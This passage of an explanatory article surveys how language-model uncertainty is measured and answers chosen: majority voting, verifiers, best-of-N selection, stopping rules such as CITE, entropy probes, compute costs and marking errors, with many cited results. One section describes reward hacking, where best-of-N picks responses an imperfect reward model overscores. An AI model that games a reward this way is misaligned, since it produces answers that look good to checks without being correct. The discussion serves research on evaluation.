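It isn't clear that finding more meanings leads to better warnings. Aichberger and colleagues tested their method with ten responses per question on four OPT models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.847 with ordinary sampling to 0.921. On TriviaQA, the average rose only from 0.824 to 0.831. On CoQA, ten steered responses contained 74% more meanings than ten ordinary ones, but the average AUROC was 0.758 with both methods.

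## Does drawing more samples lead to a better chosen answer?

Drawing more samples always raises pass@M if the model is ever right, but it doesn't always lead to a better chosen answer. Under a majority vote, it raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability 0.4. With 11 samples, pass@11 is 1 − 0.6¹¹, or 99.6%, so the right answer is almost certain to appear. To win the vote, it needs at least six of the 11 samples. The probability of that is

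Σ C(11, k) · 0.4^k · 0.6^(11−k) = 0.247, summed over k = 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 11 samples. A single sample would be right 40% of the time, so drawing ten more and voting cuts accuracy to 24.7%. If the right answer has probability 0.6 instead, the same sum gives 75.3%, up from 60%.

| Samples | pass@M, p = 0.4 | Vote is right, p = 0.4 | Vote is right, p = 0.6 |
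|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 24.7% | 75.3% |
| 51 | nearly 100% | 7% | 93% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 98% |

### Voting converges on the most probable answer

As M grows, each answer's share of the sample approaches its probability under the model, so the most probable answer eventually stays the most common. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the vote's accuracy on a question with a single most probable answer tends to 1 if that answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong. Even when it is wrong, pass@M tends to 1 as long as the model sometimes gives the right answer. Over a set of questions, voting accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is right.

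How quickly the vote settles depends on sampling error. If a meaning cluster has probability q, its share of M samples has a standard error of

√(q(1 − q)/M)

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. In the bridge example, the error for 1931 falls from about 15 percentage points with ten samples to about 8 with forty.

The winner of a vote depends on the gap between the two leading shares. If the two leading answers have probabilities q₁ and q₂, the standard error of the gap is √((q₁ + q₂ − (q₁ − q₂)²)/M). For 1931 and 1932, the true gap of 0.3 is about one standard error with ten samples and two with 36. If the probabilities are closer, at 0.35 and 0.30, the gap takes over 1,000 samples to reach two standard errors, and the less probable answer finishes ahead in about 39% of sets of 20 samples (counting ties as half). A narrow win in a small set is therefore weak evidence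 of which answer is more probable, and a second set could easily reverse it.

The number of samples a vote needs grows with the inverse square of the gap. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work showing that choosing with a verifier, a separate check on each response, needs a number that grows only with the inverse of the gap.

### What happened when researchers drew thousands of samples

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to pick the right answers with a majority vote, with a reward model (a model that scores responses) and with a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved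 most went from choosing the right answer on 40.5% of problems to 41.4%.

Extra samples helped much more where a program could check each attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the share that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But the same tests both selected and graded the attempts, so 56% is the pass@250, the share of issues that at least one of 250 attempts solved. A programmer fixing a new bug without such tests would do worse.

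Pass@M also grows more slowly than a model's average accuracy suggests. Iyengar (2026) notes in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Bay and Yearick model this variation by drawing p, the chance that one sample is right, from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The share of questions with no right answer among M samples then falls roughly as M^(−α). With α = 0.5, each halving of that share takes four times as many samples.

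Bay and Yearick also compared voting with pass@M on published sets of responses. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) makes the same comparison for a base model with about a billion parameters:

| Model and questions | Samples | One sample is right | Vote is right | A right answer is present | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% | Bay and Yearick |
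| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | Bay and Yearick |
| 1B base model, GSM8K | 32 | 21% | 46% | 77% | *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* |

In every row, voting did better than a single sample but missed some right answers that were among the samples. On MATH-500, voting stopped improving after about 64 samples. In more than half of the MATH-500 problems that voting got right, most of the model's answers were wrong, but they were scattered enough that the right answer was still the most common.

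These are small or fairly old models. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) tested 11 newer open models with up to 32 billion parameters, drawing at least 80 samples per problem. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy kept rising between 10 and 100 samples on all four sets of maths and science questions. They estimate that its voting accuracy on AIME2025, a US maths competition, would level off at 90.0%.

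Changing the distribution that the votes come from can raise the ceiling. A weighted mixture of GPT-OSS-20B and a weaker model, whose own ceiling was 73.0%, reached 93.3%. AIME2025 has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of one problem. In a harder test, the researchers chose the weights using the previous year's competition, and mixtures of three models matched or beat their best member in 106 of 165 cases.

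Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions.

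Majority voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions, because accuracy can't fall far on a question the model usually gets wrong. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time on each of two questions, where its most common answer is wrong, and 40% of the time on a third, where its most common answer is right. One sample per question gives an average accuracy of 27%. With enough samples, voting brings accuracy to about 0% on the first two questions and 100% on the third, for an average of about 33%.

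Bahuguna estimates that knowing the best number of samples for each question in advance would have added 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-sample accuracy. To approximate this, a simple system checked the first eight samples. If at least 75% agreed, it returned their answer, and otherwise it voted with 64. Its accuracy was 36.8%, almost the same as voting with 64 every time, and it used 37% fewer samples.

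Voting also has a problem when a question has several acceptable answers, because they split the vote. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) studies 126 problems about cause and effect, in which several sets of variables may be valid answers. For the fine-tuned models, voting stopped improving after 16 samples, but a program that checked each answer against the rules kept finding more valid answers up to 32 samples, the most tested.

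### Choosing with a verifier

A verifier judges a response by a criterion other than agreement with the other samples. It can be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a reward model or another language model acting as a judge. With a perfect verifier, accuracy equals pass@M. In the GSM8K experiment with the 1B base model, a perfect verifier would have raised accuracy from 46% with voting to 77%. A verifier that checked only the format of the response reached 21.3%, barely above the 20.9% of a single sample. It checked the format well enough, but format was a very weak indicator of whether the answer was right.

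A good verifier helps most where voting fails. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trains a verifier and compares it with voting. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the verifier cut the share of wrong choices from 24.7% to 3.1%. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy only from 75.4% to 76.5%. When most of a question's samples were right, voting was correct about 99% of the time on both sets, so the verifier had almost no errors to correct.

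Less accurate verifiers can do worse than voting. Komiyama and colleagues drew five answers from GPT-OSS-20B to each AIME2025 problem. Voting chose a right answer 85.4% of the time, while the other methods, which included reward models and language-model judges, did so between 75.8% and 82.9% of the time. Choosing a right answer whenever the five included one would have scored 91.0%.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the effect of a verifier's mistakes. Suppose the verifier accepts a right response with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The system returns a random accepted response, or abstains if there is none. The verifier accepts any one sample with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and the probability of returning a right answer is

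(τp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^M)

The first factor is the share of accepted responses that are right, and it doesn't depend on M. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the M responses, and it approaches 1 as M grows. With p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, s is 0.34 and the first factor is 0.53. The system returns a right answer 18% of the time with one sample, 43% with four and 52% with ten. Drawing more samples can't raise this above 53%, although pass@10 is 89%.

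Under this rule, sampling after the first accepted response does not help, because each accepted response has the same chance of being right. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted response used 5–25% less of the budget with about the same success.

Asking the verifier again doesn't necessarily help either. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The final success rate barely changed, but on GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, using nine verdicts instead of one raised it by 4.8 points with 64 samples.

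### How a verifier can choose worse answers as M grows

In Iyengar's formula, success on a single question never falls as M grows. Across many questions, however, answers that a verifier accepts after many attempts are more likely to be wrong than those it accepts early. For example, a verifier might accept every right response and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, the verifier usually accepts a response within two attempts, and only 5% of accepted responses are wrong. If the model is right 1% of the time, the first acceptance takes about 17 attempts on average, and 83% of accepted responses are wrong. Raising the limit on attempts therefore mostly adds answers to questions the model rarely gets right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this effect and reports that human experts found more false acceptances among problems that had taken more attempts.

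Whether the extra answers are worth having depends on how much harm a mistake does. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set to determine which programs were really correct. They gave a correct program a value of 1, a faulty one that passed the original tests a negative value, and no program a value of 0. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero when the penalty for a faulty program was large enough.

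They also found that a weak model's accepted programs are wrong more often than a strong model's. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs, the weak model can't catch up however many samples it draws. The strong model's accepted programs are more reliable because it writes far fewer wrong programs, not because its errors are easier to detect. Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed HumanEval's tests, but only 1.5% of those from the much weaker Vicuna-7B did.

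Systems that return the response with the highest score can get worse on a single question. This method is usually called best-of-N, where N is the number of samples. Suppose a reward model gives right responses a score of 8 and most wrong ones a 3, but one wrong response in 25 happens to have features it overvalues and gets a 10. Let the probabilities of the three scores be 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02. The system returns a right answer if the set contains an 8 and no 10, which has probability 0.98^M − 0.48^M:

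| Samples | Highest-scoring response is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

The first few samples help because the reward model separates typical right and wrong responses well. Later samples mainly increase the chance of drawing a wrong response that it scores highly. Iyengar shows that, in general, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the accuracy of the highest-scoring responses, which may be better or worse than average. With a score that combines several weak verifiers, best-of-N reached 86–93% on MATH-500 with 4 to 64 samples. On GPQA, the same score reached only about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single call to a judge.

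Researchers call this failure reward hacking because the method selects responses that score well without being good. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that it occurs when the reward model is imperfect and N is large, and proposes a more cautious selection method whose performance doesn't decline as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often one method's response beats another's. Best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking by that measure, and they give a simple variant that provably avoids it.

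### Stopping once the leader is safe

If extra votes usually confirm the current leader, the system can save money by not collecting them. The safest rule, which *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026) calls exact curtailment, is to stop when the remaining votes can't change the result. In the two-answer example, the system can stop as soon as one answer has six of the 11 votes, which takes nine samples on average.

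Stopping sooner brings some risk of choosing the wrong leader. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, compare only the two leading answers, with v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up. They first assume that every split between the two is equally likely. The votes update this to a Beta distribution for the leader's true share of the two-way split, with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1. Sampling stops once the probability that this share is above one half exceeds 0.95. Three votes to none gives 0.938, so sampling continues, and four to none gives 0.969, so it stops. The 6–3–1 bridge set gives 0.83, so sampling would continue.

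With a limit of 40 samples on most tasks, the rule cut the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 on average across 17 datasets and three models, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed ten samples instead of 40, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. Vicuna-13B, whose answers varied more, still needed about 22.

*BARS* (2026) describes one of many variants, early-stopping self-consistency, which stops sampling when a fixed number of consecutive answers agree. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) runs the Beta rule alongside a check on whether written reasoning and a generated program reach the same answer. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) proves that any sensible rule based on the vote counts of the top two answers must wait for a lead of at least two votes. If a 1–0 lead isn't enough to stop, neither is 5–4, a less decisive lead of the same size.

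Komiyama and colleagues' method allows for answers that haven't appeared yet. After each sample, it simulates 1,000 sets of answer probabilities that fit the counts so far, with a small weight reserved for unseen answers, and checks how often the most common answer so far is also the most probable. It stops when the evidence for that answer passes a threshold. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three samples matched the accuracy of always drawing ten, and about ten matched always drawing 100. Computation fell by a smaller proportion than the number of samples, because the questions that stop early also tend to have shorter responses. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the method finds the most probable answer if the threshold and the maximum number of samples both grow without limit, but the proof doesn't bound the error at any particular threshold.

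The Beta rule can pick the wrong leader more than 5% of the time, even with its threshold set at 0.95. If two answers each have a 50% chance of being sampled, the first four samples agree 12.5% of the time. The rule then stops because it calculates a 97% probability that the sampled answer is the more likely one, although the two are equally likely. Otherwise it checks again after every later sample, so it has many more chances to make the same mistake.

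Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, give a rule whose error guarantee holds no matter when sampling stops. Someone first names a candidate answer r, for example from a separate small sample. The rule then tests whether r is the model's single most probable answer, by a method that resembles betting. For each rival answer a, it starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1 + λ whenever r appears and by 1 − λ whenever a appears, so that after N_r and N_a appearances the stake is

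E = (1 + λ)^(N_r) · (1 − λ)^(N_a)

where λ is between 0 and 1. If r is no more probable than a, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For an error rate ε of 5%, CITE requires a stake of 3/ε, or 60, against the leading rival. With λ = 0.5, six votes for 1931 and three for 1932 give a stake of only 1.4. Eleven votes to none give 86. (The full method averages over several values of λ.)

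The division by three accounts for two other possible errors, both involving rival answers that haven't appeared. CITE computes a lower bound on the probability of r and an upper bound on the probability of any unseen answer, and stops sampling only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. After 12 samples, the upper bound is still about 0.35.

The expected number of samples grows roughly as 1/δ², where δ is the gap between r and its closest competing answer, plus a term that grows as r becomes rarer. On a set of emergency-room decisions, where Qwen3-30B's answers were concentrated, CITE certified the leading answer at least 98% of the time after an average of about 12 samples. In a simulation with more varied answers, it needed about 234 samples.

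An earlier rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, requires the leader to have more than half of the probability. According to *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026), the leader's votes after M samples must exceed all other votes combined by approximately √(2M(log(1/ε) + ½ log M)). With 100 samples and ε = 0.05, the leader needs about two-thirds of the votes. An answer with a probability of 0.4 would almost never qualify, even if its closest rival had only 0.1. In the simulation where CITE needed 234 samples, the earlier rule certified the leader at most 0.2% of the time with up to 2,048 samples.

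A stopping rule with a guarantee can also require more samples than a system would otherwise draw. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) analyses a rule that relies on a looser inequality than CITE's. At a 5% error rate, this rule can't stop before 53 samples, even if they all agree, so it wouldn't save any samples for a system that draws at most 20. These guarantees assume that the samples are independent, which isn't true if the model sees earlier responses while writing later ones.

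Even a valid certificate shows only which answer the model gives most often. In the two-answer example with p = 0.4, if someone named the wrong answer as the candidate, CITE would eventually certify it, and the certificate would be valid because the model does give that answer most often.

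## How well does set-level uncertainty predict wrong answers, and is it worth the cost?

Drawing ten extra samples takes roughly ten times as much compute as a single reply, so a set-level score is worth using only if it predicts errors clearly better than any score based on one response. Most tests of this have the same design. Researchers take questions with known answers and have the model answer each one once, at a temperature of 0 or close to it. They mark this answer, which stands in for the reply a user would see, as right or wrong. They then draw ten or twenty more responses to the same question, usually at temperature 1, and compute the uncertainty of that batch. A useful score tends to be higher when the first answer was wrong, and AUROC measures how reliably this holds.

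OATML and Phillips and colleagues follow this design, but Lin and colleagues grade every sampled response, and some later work grades the majority answer. If the bridge opened in 1931, researchers who grade the majority answer compare the batch's entropy of 0.898 with one right answer, while those who grade every sample compare it with six right answers and four wrong ones. AUROCs from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

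### The early results

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy in 2023 on the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, which correctly answered 51% of TriviaQA questions and 82% of CoQA questions. On TriviaQA, ten responses to a question contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model answered incorrectly and 1.9 when it answered correctly. On CoQA, where the model can read the answer in a passage, the averages were 1.8 and 1.3. This narrower gap is consistent with the lower AUROC on CoQA (0.77, compared with 0.83 on TriviaQA).

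A year later, OATML tested 30 combinations of model and question set, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790 and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across families and sizes. Entropy over wordings averaged 0.691. Two methods that learn from labelled examples scored about the same as entropy over wordings. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity averaged 0.687, and P(True) averaged 0.698. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when it is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether its main answer is true.

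OATML deliberately made these tests hard by withholding the passages that come with some of the question sets. Models given the passages made too few mistakes to study.

The best-known figure from Lin and colleagues, the rise in LLaMA's accuracy from 62% to about 90% on the less uncertain half of TriviaQA, also comes from a model that made many mistakes. Their AUARC results suggest that better models benefit less. The table shows how much of the gap in AUARC between random rejection and a perfect ranking of questions U_EigV closed:

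| Model | Accuracy on TriviaQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 26% | 89% | 77% | 65% |
| LLaMA | 61% | 92% | 79% | 70% |
| LLaMA 2 | 76% | 83% | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 66% | 51% | 45% |

On all three question sets, the score helped least with GPT-3.5, the most accurate model. A better model may make a larger share of its mistakes consistently, and the spread of its responses can't reveal those. Errors in marking the answers could produce the same pattern, since they matter more when real mistakes are rare.

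### Newer models and longer answers

Phillips and colleagues compared set-level scores on four later models, using 20 samples per question. Each cell below gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, Geometric Volume and P(True), in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | ScienceQA | MedicalQA | K-QA | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 / 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.51 / 0.68 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.62 / 0.59 |
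| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.76 / 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.59 / 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.59 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.77 / 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.55 / 0.62 |

CLAMBER tests whether a method can pick out the ambiguous queries in a set of 3,202, not whether it can predict wrong answers. The researchers had each model write 20 variations of each query and measured their spread. Semantic entropy averaged 0.52, barely above chance.

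On the other four sets, semantic entropy has an average AUROC of 0.70, Geometric Volume 0.71 and P(True) 0.69. Geometric Volume has the highest AUROC in eight of the 16 combinations, P(True) in five and semantic entropy in three. A fourth method, Semantic Volume, averages 0.66 and never has the highest. Semantic entropy and Geometric Volume both average 0.78 on TriviaQA, about the same as semantic entropy did in 2024. On the two medical sets they average only 0.66 and 0.68.

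For GPT-4o mini on K-QA, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers no better than chance. The medical answers are longer, which may be part of the reason. Two-way entailment works poorly on whole paragraphs, so nearly every response may have ended up in its own cluster.

Splitting a long answer into separate claims avoids this. OATML tried it on GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, marking 150 claims by hand. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy once the system rejected more than a fifth of the claims. A sample of 150 claims from one model is fairly weak evidence about long answers in general.

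In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 maths problems from GSM8K, 50 questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects) and 30 instructions of their own, such as listing three colours in a particular format. They drew five samples for each at temperature 0.7, extracted the final answers, computed their entropy and graded the majority answer. Entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 for Sonnet, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for Haiku and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.51 to 0.77) because the model made only 14 errors.

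Pooling the four models gives 520 combinations of prompt and model. All five samples agreed in 421 of them, and the agreed answer was wrong 9.5% of the time. In the other 99, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time. Flagging any disagreement therefore catches 61 of the 101 errors, but also flags 38 of the 419 right answers.

Part of this success comes from the 30 instructions, where the AUROC was 0.963. For these, Arana and colleagues checked whether each response obeyed the instruction, and used the result both as the extracted "answer" and to decide whether the response was right. A system that could run this check would not need to measure disagreement, because it could discard the responses that failed. The maths and multiple-choice questions are a fairer test, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.66.

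In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice clinical questions. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Testoni and Calixto drew ten responses per question, shuffled the options each time and computed the entropy of the chosen options. The entropy predicted errors well for nearly all ten models, including the smallest, which had 3 billion parameters. The two reasoning models were often among the most accurate, but their uncertainty scores weren't consistently more reliable than those of the general-purpose models.

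The newest models in these experiments, the two from Claude's 4.5 generation, date from autumn 2025. Leading models have improved a great deal since then. If the pattern in Lin and colleagues' results holds, using spread to decide which of their answers to reject will achieve a smaller share of the gain possible from rejecting all the wrong ones.

### Signals from a single response

If a service provides token probabilities, getting the probability of the answer requires no extra tokens. Asking the model how confident it is takes a few more. Hobelsberger and colleagues compared both methods with sampling on their small Llama model. In the table of AUROCs below, BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions, and SQuAD is a set of questions about passages that the model can read.

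| Signal | BoolQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one answer | 0.673 | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| Average similarity of five samples | – | 0.758 | 0.793 | – |
| Stated confidence, one response | 0.646 | 0.573 | 0.700 | 0.548 |
| Stated confidence, five responses | 0.636 | 0.746 | 0.690 | 0.736 |

The probability of a single answer predicted wrong answers better than the similarity among five sampled answers on both datasets for which the researchers report the two measures. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the researchers graded different answers in the two tests. On TriviaQA, 61% of the answers were right in the probability test and 51% in the similarity test.

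In Testoni and Calixto's tests, by contrast, semantic entropy had the best overall results, and the probability of the greedy answer did poorly for most models. The form of the answers may explain the disagreement. Their models wrote long answers that included the letter of the chosen option. The probability of such an answer depends on every word of the explanation, but they calculated semantic entropy from the letters alone. Wording has much less effect on the probability of a one-word answer. Shuffling the options may also have helped semantic entropy, because a model that is guessing could switch its choice when the order changes.

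Stated confidence from a single response was a weak predictor of wrong answers for the small Llama model because it hardly varied. On GSM8K, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65% of its answers were right. Hobelsberger and colleagues also asked the model five times and computed the majority answer's share of the total stated confidence. This raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 to 0.736, but it takes as much compute as sampling and also relies on agreement between responses.

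Larger models seem to be better at judging their own answers. Testoni and Calixto asked each model to reread its answer and rate its certainty, and these ratings tended to be more reliable for larger models. OATML saw a similar trend for P(True) and suggested that the method might become more competitive when used with very capable models. P(True) ranked first five times in the comparison by Phillips and colleagues, which gives this some support, but its results varied widely. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.86 for Qwen3-8B and 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B.

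A third option is to learn what the samples would have shown. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally at each token. To build a probe, they take a set of training questions, generate one greedy answer to each and record a hidden state. They also draw ten samples at temperature 1 and compute discrete semantic entropy. They then divide the questions into high and low entropy at the cut-off γ that minimises

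Σ (H(x) − H̄_low)² + Σ (H(x) − H̄_high)²

where H(x) is the entropy for question x. The first sum covers questions below the cut-off and the second those above it, and H̄_low and H̄_high are the two groups' averages. Finally, they train a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum turned into a probability, to predict from the hidden state which group a question belongs to.

Training the probe requires 11 responses per question but no known correct answers, so any collection of questions will do. Once trained, the probe needs only one response. It can also work from the last token of the question, with slightly lower accuracy, so a system could decline a question before generating an answer.

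The probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. To check that the probe responds to uncertainty and not just to the type of question, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the passages that go with the TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, although it had been trained without passages. On BioASQ, however, the researchers suspect that some of the probe's success came from recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers.

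Probes trained to predict semantic entropy predicted wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions. On new kinds of question, their AUROC was 2 to 11 percentage points higher, depending on the model. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten sampled responses. They also can't be used with a service that returns only text, and, like semantic entropy itself, they miss errors that the model makes consistently.

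### Counting the calls

The table shows how many calls to the main model one question requires, including the call that produces the answer, and how many pairs of responses a second model has to compare for meaning.

| Method | Calls to the main model | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy probe, once trained | 1 | 0 |
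| Entropy of five extracted answers | 5 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy with ten samples | 11 | 9 to 45 |
| P(True) with ten samples | 12 | 0 |
| U_EigV or U_Deg with 20 samples | 20 | 190 |
| Geometric Volume with 20 samples | 21 | 0 |

With ten samples, semantic entropy needs nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, while U_EigV and U_Deg always need all 45. Each comparison usually takes two runs, one in each direction. Geometric Volume instead runs an encoder once per response.

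Kuhn and colleagues argue that the comparisons add little time because their NLI model is so small that one comparison takes less time than generating a single token with the main model. This argument does not hold when a general-purpose model makes the comparisons, as GPT-3.5 did in OATML's work on sentence-length answers. One question could then need up to 90 calls to compare responses, in addition to 11 calls to generate responses.

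Checking a long answer takes many more model calls. OATML's biographies averaged about seven claims each. With six questions per claim and three new answers per question, one biography needs about 130 extra answers, in addition to the calls that split the text into claims and write the questions. Comparing the four answers to each question could take up to 12 further calls, or about 500 for the whole biography.

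Using fewer samples saves money and makes predictions of wrong answers only modestly worse. Phillips and colleagues found that the AUROC of Geometric Volume on TriviaQA was 0.705 with five samples, 0.731 with ten, 0.744 with 15 and 0.752 with 20. Going from ten samples to 20 doubled the sampling cost and raised AUROC by 0.021. The adaptive method of Ciosek and colleagues makes a similar saving without using the same number of samples for every question.

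Whether sampling is worth the extra computation depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, drawing five samples instead of one took 2,080 extra responses and caught 61 wrong answers, or about 34 extra responses per error caught. Suppose a better model is wrong only 5% of the time, and disagreement among its samples still catches 60% of errors and flags 9% of right answers. On 1,000 questions, the model would give 50 wrong answers. Catching 30 of them would take 4,000 extra responses, or about 133 each. Sampling would also flag about 86 right answers, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be false, even though the AUROC would be the same for both models.

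The same computation could also be used to improve answers. When the samples disagreed, Arana and colleagues asked the models again with an instruction to reason step by step, which raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%. Asking again for every prompt used 29% more tokens and raised accuracy to 100%, which is surprisingly high given that the models had first missed between 18% and 40% of the multiple-choice questions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain comes from step-by-step reasoning itself and that they had no control to separate this from the benefit of choosing the right prompts. For anyone who cares mainly about accuracy, reasoning step by step about every question was the better use of tokens in this test.

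### When the marking is wrong

An AUROC is only as good as the marks behind it. Kuhn and colleagues and Phillips and colleagues marked short answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the response and a reference answer. It then combines that sequence's share of the response with its share of the reference. If the reference is a single word and a response of n words contains it once, the score is

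ROUGE-L = 2/(n + 1)

Both groups set the pass mark at 0.3 for word overlap with the reference answer. If that answer is "Paris", a five-word response containing it scores 0.33 and passes, but "The capital of France is Paris" has six words, scores 0.29 and fails. The wrong answer "It is not Paris" scores 0.4 and passes. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy still performed well when they repeated their tests with exact matching and another word-overlap measure, but all of these measures compare wording.

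Mistakes of this kind can make a useless score look excellent. Suppose that every reference is one word, that half of a model's responses have three words and half have eight, and that 80% of each kind are correct. ROUGE-L marks all the long responses wrong. A score that counts words would have a real AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. But its measured AUROC would be 0.92, because five-sixths of the responses marked wrong are long and all those marked right are short. The unnormalised probability of a response has the same weakness, because it falls as the response gets longer.

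Errors in marking answers can change which uncertainty method ranks first when the marking and an uncertainty score are both sensitive to answer length, even if every method is tested against the same marks (Santilli and colleagues, 2025, cited by Phillips and colleagues). Santilli and colleagues found that, of the common ways to mark answers, using a language model as the judge was the least affected by length. Phillips and colleagues used this method for their medical questions.

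The judge's mistakes can make an uncertainty score look less predictive than it is. Lin and colleagues checked their GPT-3.5 judge by hand and found it about 95% accurate. If its mistakes are random and half of a model's answers are wrong, a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 will have a measured AUROC of 0.77. But if the model is right 95% of the time, half of the answers the judge marks wrong will actually be right, and the same score's measured AUROC will be only 0.65. This may explain some of the decline from LLaMA to GPT-3.5 in the table of AUARC results, and tests on today's models would need far more accurate marking than tests on LLaMA did.

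As a remedy, Phillips and colleagues point to a proposal by Ielanskyi and colleagues (2026) to average the marks from several variants of the judge. Averaging removes random mistakes but not mistakes that the judges share. The judges in Iyengar's data often accepted the same wrong answers, so many errors would remain.

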